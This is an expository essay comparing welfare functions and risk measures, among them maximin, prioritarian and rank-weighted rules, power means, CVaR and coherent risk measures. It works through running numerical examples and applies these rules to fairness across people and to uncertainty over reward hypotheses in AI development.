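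Finally, the principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to separate decisions about who gets what. The payoff table poses almost exactly the problem of how best, in the abstract, to divide a given stock of goods among particular people whose desires are known. Rawls says of this problem that "there is simply no answer to this question".

Rawls anticipated confusion between his criterion for fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty. He avoids the name "maximin criterion" in the book because economists already used it for the rule. Rawls (1974) accepts the name in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* but insists that the criterion and the rule are "two very different things".

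A developer may have good reasons to train a chatbot to raise the lowest of ten users' reward scores, but calling this objective "Rawlsian" doesn't justify it. The lowest score may belong to a wealthy person with tastes that are hard to satisfy. The formula also lets the developer raise that score at the expense of users' privacy or freedom of expression, whereas Rawls would secure basic liberties first. The label also makes it easy to skip asking which groups count as disadvantaged, and by what measure. Gibson calls maximin and leximin "loosely Rawlsian in inspiration", which seems about right.

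Rawls thinks cases like Arrow's medical procedures would rarely arise in a just society, because gains at the top would usually raise the bottom too. Arrow finds this hard to believe, since a government can always cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise and fall together, maximin and the utilitarian rule would recommend the same policies.

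### Priority by absolute level

Prioritarians want to give the worse-off extra weight without giving them all of it. Their rule is

W = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Each extra point of well-being adds something to the total, but less than the point before it. If g is the square root, the averages are 2.85 for A, 2.45 for B and 2.91 for C, so C wins. Moving from A to C takes ten points in all from nine people and gives only five to the person who had nothing. But the five points add 2.24 to the sum of square roots, and the losses subtract only 1.63.

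Derek Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture. Parfit (2012) imagines, in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, a choice between helping Tom, who is very badly off, and giving a slightly larger benefit to Ted, who is very well off. In one version, help would raise Tom from 10 to 20 or Ted from 80 to 91. A utilitarian helps Ted. The square-root rule values Tom's gain at 1.31 and Ted's at 0.60, so it favors helping Tom.

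How much priority the worse-off get depends on g. In the 1991 lecture, Parfit discussed Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one who has a serious health condition. Moving to the city, where treatment is available, would give the children welfare levels of 20 and 10 respectively, while moving to the suburbs would give them 25 and 9. Parfit used the case to introduce the priority view and explain why someone might choose the city without valuing equality for its own sake. But the suburbs are better under the square-root rule, by 8 to 7.63, and also if we add logarithms. With a more concave function, such as g(x) = −1/x, the city is slightly better. The priority view therefore doesn't determine which move is better in this case unless g is specified.

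Economists were using similar formulas decades earlier. In a 1970 article on income distributions, Atkinson summed a concave power of each person's income and found the equal income for everyone that would be just as good. In the running example, with square roots, policy A is as good as giving everyone 8.10, and C is as good as giving everyone 8.45. Serge-Christophe Kolm used the exponential function g(x) = −exp(−βx) for a similar purpose.

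Applying such a function to income is different from applying it to well-being. Utilitarians can agree that an extra pound matters more to a poor person, because it does more for that person's well-being. Prioritarians add that an extra unit of well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less of it.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether that second claim adds anything. If √x determines how much a life counts, why not call √x the person's well-being and add that up instead? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being needs its own justification, and that nobody should choose one just so that a moral ranking can be written as a sum. This is a reasonable answer for philosophers who have a justified measure. Reward-model scores usually lack that justification, so taking the square root of a score doesn't show that a developer is giving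 priority to anybody.

### Priority by rank

The rank-weighted rule lines people up from worst-off to best-off and gives each place in the line a weight:

W = λ₁x₍₁₎ + λ₂x₍₂₎ + … + λₙx₍ₙ₎, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest number and x₍ₙ₎ the highest. The economist John Weymark introduced this family in 1981 as a generalisation of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The economist Menahem Yaari published a theory of choice under risk with the same structure in 1987.

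Buchak defends a rank-weighted rule by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. To set the weights, she divides a distribution into benefits, some of which reach everyone and others only the people near the top. A benefit that reaches the best-off share s of the population counts for its size times I(s), where I is an "importance function" with I(0) = 0 and I(1) = 1.

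Under policy C, everyone has at least 5, nine people have at least another 3, and eight of those nine have 1 more. With I(s) = s², C scores 5 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.64 × 1 = 8.07, and A scores slightly more, 0.81 × 10 = 8.10. With I(s) = s³, benefits that don't reach the worst-off count for less, so C scores 7.70 and A scores 7.29. The utilitarian rule is the case I(s) = s. Maximin is the case where I(s) is zero for every share below 1, so only benefits that reach everyone count.

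Buchak gives an example in which 20% of a society have a well-being of 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7. The average is 4.01, so a utilitarian slightly prefers this society to one where everyone has 4. With I(s) = s², the unequal society scores only 3.10, while the equal one still scores 4 and is therefore better.

### Does it matter how other people are doing?

Both families favour the worse-off, and in the running example they can agree on C. To tell them apart, change the well-being of someone whom the choice doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia does this with three people and the rank weights 3, 2 and 1:

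| | Able | Baker | Rick | Rank-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, Rick well off | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Second option, Rick well off | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| First option, Rick badly off | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Second option, Rick badly off | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

The second option always gives Able four more points and takes ten from Baker. When Rick has 70, Able is at the bottom with a weight of 3, so Able's gain is worth 12 against Baker's loss of 10, and the second option is better. When Rick has 10, he is at the bottom instead. Able's weight drops to 2, the gain is worth only 8, and the first option is better. A prioritarian rule adds the same g(70) or g(10) to both options, so Rick's score can't change which one is better. This property is called separability.

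Parfit compares the worse-off to mountaineers, who find it hard to breathe because of their altitude and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, he argues, a benefit to Tom matters more because of Tom's absolute level, whether or not Ted is better off. Adding 10 to every number in the running example shows what this implies. The rank-weighted ranking stays the same. The square-root rule switches from C to A, with averages of 4.34 and 4.30, because nobody is now close to zero. (Kolm's exponential function is an exception among prioritarian rules, since adding the same amount to everyone leaves its ranking unchanged.)

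Parfit also gave a well-known argument for separability, originally against a different theory. It seems absurd that research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived could affect a decision that concerns only people alive today. Such research could affect the decision under a rank-weighted rule that includes everyone who has ever lived.

The philosopher Larry Temkin disagrees. He imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet by making a sacrifice. The planet's inhabitants have the same absolute level of wellbeing, and would gain the same benefit, whether everyone else in the universe is better or worse off than they are. Temkin thinks the travellers should accept a larger sacrifice if everyone else is better off. Prioritarians reply that the benefit is worth the same either way, though if everyone else is worse off, the travellers may regret that they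 cannot send the asteroid to people who need it more.

Because prioritarian rules are separable, a developer using one to compare two versions of a chatbot can ignore users whom both versions would treat identically. Under a rank-weighted rule, the developer needs to know how well off those users are, because their welfare can still determine which version is better.

Two further properties help distinguish the rules. The Pigou–Dalton condition requires a rule to favour any transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person that narrows the gap between them and leaves total well-being unchanged. Continuity requires that a sufficiently small change in people's well-being never overturns a strict preference.

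| Rule | Best policy | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | B | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prioritarian | C with square roots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted, strictly falling weights | A with s², C with s³ | Yes | No | Yes |

Among impartial rules that depend only on well-being and always count a gain to someone as an improvement if nobody loses, only prioritarian rules have all three properties. Whether this is a strong argument for them depends mostly on whether one accepts separability, which Temkin and Buchak reject.

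### The levelling-down objection

Many egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit points out that this belief has an awkward implication. If some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, it implies that it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind, because that would remove the inequality, even though everyone would be worse off.

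Moderate egalitarians reply that they care about well-being too, so they would still judge universal blindness to be worse overall. Parfit thinks this misses the point, because their view still counts the blindness as an improvement in one respect. He considers the levelling-down objection forceful but not decisive. Temkin argues that it relies on the mistaken assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. His counterexample is a woman who can either conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child who will be happy. Waiting seems better, but it is hard to say for whom. Prioritarians can answer that levelling down looks wrong even without the assumption. If four people could have well-being levels of 3, 7, 10 and 15, it is hard to see what would be better about levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5, which leave the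 worst-off much worse off.

None of the welfare functions above favors leveling down. Maximin comes closest, since it ranks policy A equal to a policy that gives all ten people nothing. A formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality can favor it. For example, the variance penalty with c = 2 scores A at −9 and a policy that gives everyone nothing at 0. If the columns are people, a developer who followed this formula would take everything from nine people to make them equal to the tenth.

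Some inequality penalties are harmless. Any continuous, impartial ranking of well-being that satisfies Pigou–Dalton can be rewritten as total well-being minus a measure of inequality. With square roots, for example, A's average of 9 minus a penalty of 0.90 gives the 8.10 from Atkinson's method. An egalitarian and a prioritarian can therefore use the same formula and disagree only about why it is right. Buchak also denies that her rank-weighted rule values equality in itself. She believes that the claims of people who are relatively worse off take priority, and under her rule a loss to one person is never an improvement when nobody else gains.

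### One dial from the average to the minimum

Recent work in reinforcement learning often uses a family called power means, or p-means. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define it for people with strictly positive outcomes as

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

for values of p up to 1. At p = 0, where this formula breaks down, they use the limit, which is the nth root of the product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. Economists call this Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Under it, halving one person's outcome exactly cancels doubling another's. At p = −∞ the power mean is the minimum.

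In the running example, policy A contains a zero, so the table below gives the limit of A's score as that entry approaches zero from above.

| p | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8.5 | A |
| 1/2 | 8.10 | 6 | 8.45 | C |
| 0 (Nash) | 0 | 6 | 8.39 | C |
| −1 | 0 | 6 | 8.24 | C |
| −∞ | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |

Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian rule, and p = −∞ gives maximin. Every value in between gives a prioritarian ranking, with p = 1/2 corresponding to square roots, p = 0 to logarithms and p = −1 to −1/x. Leximin is not in this family, although for any two lists a sufficiently negative p produces the same ranking. The rank-weighted rules are also outside it, except for the average and the minimum, which belong to both families. Rawls's difference principle is not in the family either, because no value of p gives priority to liberties or identifies a social group.

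Kim and colleagues call the minimum "egalitarian" welfare, which can mislead as much as "Rawlsian". The minimum is 6 whether all ten people have 6 or one has 6 and the other nine have 1,000, so it does not measure equality.

A is best when p is above about 0.63, B when it is below about −12.6, and C in between. In larger problems, a small change in p can lead to a very different policy, and few people have firm views about whether p should be 0.5 or −2. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a short list of policies, called a portfolio, that contains a good option for every p. The developer chooses a fraction α, and for each p at least one policy in the portfolio must score at least α times the best achievable score.

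Their method works because a power mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's score at one value of p is at least α times the best achievable score at some higher value. Then the policy also scores at least α times the best achievable at every value between the two, so the search can skip to the higher value. The number of policies needed depends on α and the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but their bound on it does not grow with the number of people.

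One of their tests concerned a health programme with too few staff to contact everyone enrolled. With α = 0.60, three policies were enough, and each helped different age and education groups. Staff could compare the effects on those groups instead of debating which exponent to use. For the ten people in the running example, policy C would be enough by itself for any α up to 0.83. It reaches 94% of the best score at p = 1, 83% at p = −∞, and at least 83% in between.

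## Which risk measures and welfare functions are the same formula

At a tail share of 30%, policy C's CVaR is 7.33 whether the columns are reward hypotheses or people. CVaR is therefore both a risk measure and a welfare function, and it belongs to the rank-weighted family. Prioritarian rules match a different group of risk measures.

### CVaR as a rank-weighted rule

With n equally weighted columns, CVaR averages the worst q × n of them. If q × n is a whole number, each of those columns gets a weight of 1/(q × n) and the rest get zero. With ten columns and q = 30%, the worst three each get 1/3 and the other seven get zero, so C scores (5 + 8 + 9)/3 = 7.33. At q = 15%, the tail covers one and a half columns, so the worst column gets 2/3, the second worst gets 1/3, and the other eight get zero. The weights never increase from worst-off to best-off, which is all that the rank-weighted family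 requires.

Buchak writes the same family using I(s), the weight of a benefit that reaches only the best-off share s. Under CVaR such a benefit counts only if it reaches someone in the tail. The best-off share s overlaps the worst-off share q by s − (1 − q), if that is positive, and CVaR divides the overlap by q:

I(s) = max(0, (s − (1 − q))/q)

At q = 30%, I(0.9) is 2/3 and I(0.8) is 1/3, so policy C's benefits of 5, 3 and 1 have a weighted total of 5 + 2 + 0.33 = 7.33, as before. The formula becomes the utilitarian rule at q = 100% and becomes maximin as q shrinks.

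Buchak uses the same kind of function for gambles, where it gives the weight of the best share of possible outcomes. She requires that the function never fall, but leaves open whether it must always rise. CVaR's function never falls, but it doesn't always rise. At q = 30%, raising the chance of a benefit from 10% to 60% adds nothing to a gamble's value, because I is zero at both points.

### Building the rest of the family

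Every other rank-weighted rule is a weighted average of CVaRs. Suppose the rule's weights λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ sum to one, and set λₙ₊₁ = 0. Give the average of the worst k people a weight of

k × (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

and add these up for k = 1 to n. The person ranked i belongs to every tail with k ≥ i, and from each one receives 1/k of its weight, or λₖ − λₖ₊₁. In the sum from k = i to n, everything cancels except λᵢ, which is the weight that person should have.

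For ten people and I(s) = s², the weights from worst-off to best-off are 0.19, 0.17, 0.15 and so on down to 0.01. The matching mixture puts 2% on the worst-off person, 4% on the average of the worst two, and so on up to 18% on the average of the worst nine, with the remaining 10% on the mean of all ten. For policy C, the mixture gives 8.07, the same as Buchak's method.

That score is also the average well-being of the worse-off of two people picked at random (allowing the same person twice), because the chance that both have at least a given level is the square of the share who do. Dividing the score by the mean and subtracting the result from one gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (2019) notes that insurers apply the general formula to losses and economists apply it to incomes. *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of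 statistical functionals* (2021) lists three names for it: distorted expectations, distortion risk measures and Gini-type functionals. A closely related name in finance is spectral risk measures. Ideas have also moved from welfare to finance. For example, *Extended Gini-type measures of risk and variability* (2017) shows that a risk measure built from the Gini index is spectral.

Rank-weighted rules are built from CVaRs, so if one policy's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every tail share, it is at least as good under every such rule. Royset gives the corresponding result for risk measures. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, gives a version for incomes. When two distributions have the same mean, all concave welfare functions rank them the same way exactly when their Lorenz curves don't cross. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest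 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. The generalised Lorenz curve, which is not divided by the mean, has a height of q × CVaR at each share q. The generalised curves for policies A, B and C do cross, so a developer has to choose how much the tail should count.

### The worst-off group of a given size

An evaluator who distrusts the stated probabilities can compute CVaR as the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the columns, without multiplying any column's weight by more than 1/q. This calculation has a more natural interpretation when the columns are people.

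Suppose a group makes up a share a of the population, where a is at least q. Averaging over that group alone multiplies its members' weights by 1/a, which is at most 1/q and so within the limit. Conversely, any reweighting within the limit gives the average over a group of size q, in which each person counts for q times their new weight, which is never more than their original weight. So the lowest average Ms. Ambiguous can reach is the average for the worst-off group of size q.

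*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this result to audit prediction models. The people a model serves worst may share a combination of traits, such as age and race, that nobody thought to check. The auditor therefore chooses which traits may define a group and how small a group may be, and estimates the average error in the worst such group. In one test, four models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. A plain linear regression did about as well as the other three, even for the worst 5%, but in that group the models' prediction loss was up to six times the overall average.

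Li and colleagues also ask the reverse question of how small a group can be before its average falls below an acceptable level. If that level is 7, policy C meets it for every group of at least 25% of the population, policy A only for groups of at least 33%, and policy B for none. They say their approach puts Rawls's theory of justice into practice, but prediction error is not one of Rawls's primary goods, and their worst-off group need not be a recognisable social group.

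### The axioms of coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four conditions. They usually state them for losses. Here they are with higher numbers better:

| Condition | Requirement | Meaning for people |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising some columns and lowering none never lowers the score | A gain that costs nobody anything never makes things worse |
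| Translation | Adding 1 to every column adds 1 to the score | Priority depends on the gaps between people, not on how well off they all are |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every column doubles the score | The unit of measurement doesn't affect the ranking |
| Concavity (convexity for losses) | Averaging two policies, column by column, scores at least the average of their scores | A compromise is never worse than the average of the policies it combines |

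In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed these as conditions for fairness. They consider a classifier, such as a program that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and compute its average error for each group, for example men and women. Ordinary training minimises the average over groups, and they replace that average with a risk measure. They add a technical continuity condition and two substantive conditions, aversity and law invariance. Aversity requires unequal errors to score worse than equal errors with the same mean. Law invariance requires the score to depend only on how errors are distributed, not on which group has which error.

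Williamson and Menon conclude that every "fairness risk measure" is a coherent risk measure. This follows immediately because their definition includes the conditions for coherence. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) cites the result as a proof that natural axioms lead to coherent risk measures. The more important question is whether the axioms are natural for people, and Williamson and Menon's arguments for them vary in strength.

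Monotonicity is the hardest to reject, since it prevents levelling down. Like the variance penalty, the mean minus the standard deviation can violate it. If ten people have nothing, giving one of them 10 lowers this score from 0 to 1 − 3 = −2. Williamson and Menon exclude this kind of rule because they say it violates convexity. That reason seems mistaken, because Royset lists the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation among the convex measures of loss.

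The translation condition is more controversial. It is easy to accept in finance, where adding a million pounds to every possible loss means a bank needs a million more in reserve. Williamson and Menon argue that adding the same loss to every group leaves unfairness unchanged. A prioritarian can agree that the gaps are unchanged and still think help for the worst-off has become more urgent, because they are now worse off in absolute terms.

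Williamson and Menon call positive homogeneity desirable but not essential. The entropic value doesn't satisfy it, so changing the scale can change which policy is best. With β = 0.05, policy A is best when outcomes are measured from 0 to 10, but C is best if the developer measures the same outcomes from 0 to 100 and keeps the same β. Power means satisfy homogeneity but not translation. Among rules that add up some function of each person's well-being, only the utilitarian rule satisfies both conditions when scores are expressed as the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it.

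For an investor, concavity means that diversification doesn't increase risk. Williamson and Menon defend it on the grounds that, without it, a developer could reduce the measured risk just by dividing the population into more groups. For people, concavity is also a claim about mixing policies. If one chatbot policy gives religious users 10 and secular users 0, and another does the reverse, a system that alternates between them gives everyone 5 on average. Alternating is plausibly no worse than either policy if people use the system often, but this is less obvious if each person asks only one question.

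Law invariance means only that equally probable hypotheses are interchangeable when the rule is applied to reward hypotheses, but it means anonymity when the rule is applied to people. Williamson and Menon consider anonymity clearly desirable, though it prevents the rule from giving a group extra priority because of past discrimination. A developer who wants to give that priority has to change the groups' weights before applying the rule, which Williamson and Menon allow.

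They tested CVaR on a standard census dataset, with gender as the sensitive feature. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9, which shrinks the tail, generally narrowed the gap in errors between men and women and made predictions less accurate overall. With two groups of equal weight, however, any tail share of one half or less gives the same objective, the error of the worse-served group. Five of their nine settings should therefore have been equivalent. (Their formula for a finite number of groups also averages the worst nα of them, where their own definition implies n(1 − α).)

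### Beyond a single mixture

Coherent, law-invariant rules form a slightly larger family than the rank-weighted rules. Li and colleagues describe this family using a theorem that Kusuoka published in 2001. Each rule they describe uses a set of mixtures of CVaRs, scores the policy with each mixture, and keeps the lowest score. Every rule of this form is coherent and law-invariant. If the population has no indivisible units and some technical conditions hold, every coherent, law-invariant rule also has this form. A rank-weighted rule is the case where the set contains only one mixture.

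No fixed list of weights by rank can reproduce the rule that Dentcheva and Tian use. Stated for payoffs, the rule is the mean minus κ times the average shortfall below the mean, where κ is between 0 and 1. The same score results from giving weight κq to CVaR at tail share q and weight 1 − κq to the mean, then choosing the q that makes the total lowest. At κ = 1, policy A scores 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 and C scores 8.5 − 0.4 = 8.1, so they tie. The total is lowest at q = 10% for A and q = 20% for C, because one person is below the mean under A and two are below it under C. The weights therefore change with the number of people below the mean.

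A payoff table with a few groups doesn't meet the condition about indivisible units, which Li and colleagues call mild. If two groups make up 40% and 60% of the population, a rule that counts only the larger group satisfies all four coherence conditions. It also satisfies law invariance, because swapping the groups' outcomes produces a different distribution, and law invariance only requires equal treatment of outcomes with the same distribution. Williamson and Menon's aversity condition excludes this rule but still allows milder favouritism. Their axioms therefore guarantee less anonymity than they appear to when groups differ in size.

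### The weights in a mean–CVaR mixture

Brown and colleagues' robots maximised λ times the mean plus 1 − λ times CVaR, and Dentcheva and Tian use the same mixture across groups. Every column receives λ/n from the mean, and each column in the tail receives a further (1 − λ)/(q × n). A column in the tail therefore counts for

1 + (1 − λ)/(λ × q)

times as much as a column outside it. With λ = 0.5 and q = 20%, this is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6. In a table of ten columns, each of the worst two has a weight of 0.30 and each of the others has 0.05. C scores 7.5, A scores 7 and B scores 6.

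| | q = 50% | q = 20% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| λ = 0.1 | 19 | 46 | 181 |

The ratio for "half mean, half CVaR" can be 3 or 21 depending on the tail share, even though the mix sounds like a moderate compromise. If the columns are hypotheses, a ratio of 6 means acting as if each hypothesis in the worst fifth were six times as probable as each of the others. If the columns are people, a one-point gain for someone in the worst-off fifth justifies taking almost six points from someone outside it. Developers would probably find these ratios easier to discuss than λ.

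The rule uses only two weights, so it gives no priority to the worst-off within the tail. Under policy C, taking a point from the person who has 5 and giving it to the person who has 8 leaves the score at 7.5. A rule with strictly falling weights would give a lower score after that transfer.

### Prioritarian rules match expected utility

A risk-averse decision-maker can average a concave utility u(x) over possible outcomes, which is the same calculation as the prioritarian sum of g(x) over people. If u and g are the square root function, policy A is equivalent to 8.10 in both cases. Economists call this number the equally distributed equivalent when the columns are people and the certainty equivalent when they are possible outcomes. If g is Kolm's exponential function, the equivalent is the entropic value. According to *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type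 Orderings* (2011), most common inequality measures fit this expected-utility form, and the Gini index is the main exception.

| Risk measure over hypotheses | Welfare function over people |
|---|---|
| Mean | Utilitarian |
| Worst case | Maximin |
| CVaR | Average of the worst-off share q |
| Mean–CVaR mixture | Rank-weighted, with two weights |
| Spectral or distortion risk measure, averse to risk | Rank-weighted |
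| Expected concave utility | Prioritarian |
| Entropic value | Prioritarian, with Kolm's exponential function |

To see that CVaR belongs with the rank-weighted rules, take three people and a tail that contains the worst-off two. The choice of policy affects Ana and Ben but not Cy:

| | Ana | Ben | Cy | CVaR, q = 2/3 | Square roots, Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Cy well off | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.00 |
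| Second policy, Cy well off | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.69 |
| First policy, Cy badly off | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.00 |
| Second policy, Cy badly off | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.69 |

When Cy is well off, Ben is in the tail and his loss of three points outweighs Ana's gain of one, so the first policy ranks higher. When Cy is badly off, Ben is outside the tail and his loss doesn't count, so the second policy ranks higher. The square-root rule ranks the first policy higher in both cases. The ranking by entropic value doesn't depend on Cy either. It puts the first policy higher at β = 0.1 and the second higher at β = 1.

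If the three columns are reward hypotheses, a hypothesis under which both policies do equally well can determine which one CVaR ranks higher. Buchak points out that separability between people corresponds to the sure-thing principle for gambles, which says that outcomes two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Rejecting one of these principles doesn't commit someone to rejecting the other.

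### Gains outside the tail

CVaR is only weakly monotonic. At q = 20%, policy C scores 6.5, the average of 5 and 8. Raising the other eight people from 9 to 10, or cutting them from 9 to 8, leaves the score at 6.5. A developer who maximised this score alone could end up with any of these three policies.

*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) warns that in practice both the worst-case objective and CVaR can needlessly harm better-off groups. The danger is greatest when some cases are easy enough for a model to classify perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward the model for classifying them perfectly once a harder group determines the score.

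Putting some weight on the mean solves the problem. With λ = 0.5, raising the eight people to 10 increases the score from 7.5 to 7.9. Any λ above zero gives every column a positive weight, so a gain that harms nobody always raises the score. The same fix works for reward hypotheses, where pure CVaR gives a developer no reason to prefer an excellent system to a mediocre one if they differ only under hypotheses outside the tail.

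### Moving results from one reading to the other

Williamson and Menon trained their classifier with Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula from finance, using groups in place of market outcomes. If the original training problem is convex, the new one is too, so protecting the worst-served groups doesn't make training much harder.

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows that testing for CVaR can take fewer samples than testing for the worst case. The paper measures how far a model's performance for each group differs from the overall average. A test for the largest gap needs a number of randomly sampled examples that grows in proportion to the number of groups, and twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million groups. A test for the CVaR of the gaps needs a number that grows at most with the square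 root of the number of groups, which is about a thousand here (ignoring a factor that depends on the required precision). However, CVaR never exceeds the largest gap, so the test can miss a single small group that the model serves very badly. The same mathematics would apply to a developer checking a policy against a million reward hypotheses using noisy pass-or-fail results.

The reasons for using CVaR in one setting may not apply in the other. Ms. Ambiguous gives bad columns more weight because the stated probabilities may be wrong. A developer who gives worse-off groups more weight may know exactly how many people are in each group, and in that case doubt about the weights can't be the reason. The tail share also needs a different justification. Li and colleagues suggest 5% for the warfarin data because that is the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. This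 is a reason to care about groups of that size, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to ignore a reward hypothesis with a probability of 4%.

Someone can consistently be cautious about uncertainty without being cautious about differences between people, and vice versa. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) describes planners who take a weighted sum of the payoffs to different groups in each possible state of the world, then apply entropic values to the uncertainty about which state will occur. Such a planner can be averse to risk without giving extra weight to a group for being worse off. A developer could just as consistently do the opposite by using the mean over reward hypotheses and CVaR over people.

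## The veil of ignorance as a reason to treat people like possible outcomes

The veil of ignorance argument nevertheless ties the choice of a welfare function to attitudes towards risk. Suppose you had to choose between policies A, B and C before learning which of the ten people you would be. Each person's column would then be a possible outcome for you, and your attitude to risk would determine how much the worst column mattered. If this is also the fair way to choose for a whole society, there is a better reason to use a risk measure as a welfare function than that the two use the same mathematics.

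### One device and three welfare functions

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist Harsanyi imagines a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official at best. This is only a personal preference; to make a moral judgement, the capitalist would have to choose as if he didn't know what his position would be under either system. Harsanyi first proposed this test in 1953. Rawls used a similar idea from 1957 and gave it its familiar names. In his version, people choose principles for their society in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims.

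The argument has four steps:

1. The fair distribution is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be.
2. These people either can or cannot assign a probability to being each member of society.
3. They choose by whatever decision rule is rational for someone with that information.
4. Society should adopt the ranking they reach.

Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak all start with a chooser behind the veil of ignorance and hold that society should adopt what that person would choose, but they disagree about the probabilities and the decision rule. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of n people, and assumes that a rational person maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of what the outcomes are worth. If being person i is worth xᵢ, that average is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, so the chooser ranks societies as a utilitarian does. Rawls allows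 no probabilities and argues for maximin, which picks the society whose worst-off person is best off. Buchak keeps the equal chances but lets the chooser give worse outcomes extra weight.

| | Chance of being each person | Decision rule | Welfare function | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Equal | Expected utility | Utilitarian | A |
| Rawls | Unknown | Maximin | Difference principle, read as maximin | B |
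| Buchak | Equal | Risk-weighted expected utility | Rank-weighted | A with s², C with s³ |

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) turns the original position into a game that produces all three kinds of rule. A "Dæmon" creates a world, and a hostile "Angel" then decides who the Dæmon will be in it. If the Angel can choose anyone, the Dæmon will be the worst-off person and should maximise the minimum. If the Angel has to give everyone an equal chance, the Dæmon should maximise the average. If the Angel has a fixed list of unequal probabilities and can only decide who gets which, the result is a rank-weighted rule.

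The Angel could also be required to leave everyone at least half of their equal chance. It would then put the other half of the probability on the worst-off person, and the Dæmon would do best to maximise half the mean plus half the minimum. Policy A scores 4.5 on this measure, B scores 6 and C scores 6.75. The Angel plays the same role as the adversary who reweights reward hypotheses. The game shows how the rules are related, but somebody still has to decide how far the Angel should be able to change the probabilities.

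### Equal chances or none

Rawls accepts that if people behind the veil used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objects to relying on probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid relying on such probabilities. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. You act as if the result you bet on is at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome is almost certain, and Harsanyi sees no reason for anyone to be almost certain of being the worst-off member of society.

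Harsanyi also suggests that equal chances may simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight, and Buchak adopts this interpretation. It answers Rawls well, because nobody faces this lottery and the theorist stipulates its odds. But it means that the equal treatment comes from a moral principle the theorist builds into the lottery, not from anything people learn by imagining it.

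Rawls defends maximin only for decisions in which people cannot assign probabilities, care little about getting more than maximin would guarantee, and could end up far below that guarantee under every alternative. Policy B guarantees 6. These conditions might hold if A were the only alternative, since A could leave a person with nothing. They look doubtful once C is available, because C gives eight people out of ten a 9 and its worst result is only one point below B's.

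### Counterexamples to maximin

Harsanyi thinks that anyone who took maximin seriously would make absurd decisions. Suppose you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of staying is a dull job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin favours New York, however unlikely a crash is. A strict follower of maximin could also never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

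Rawls can answer that this case doesn't meet his conditions, since the traveller has a lot to gain from the better job and knows that a crash is very unlikely. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would have worked about as well.

Harsanyi's other examples concern justice directly. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, as Harsanyi interprets it, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. On the same interpretation, a society with some resources to spare should use them to teach a person with a severe intellectual disability to tie their shoelaces, even if it could instead use them to educate a gifted mathematician who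 badly wants to learn.

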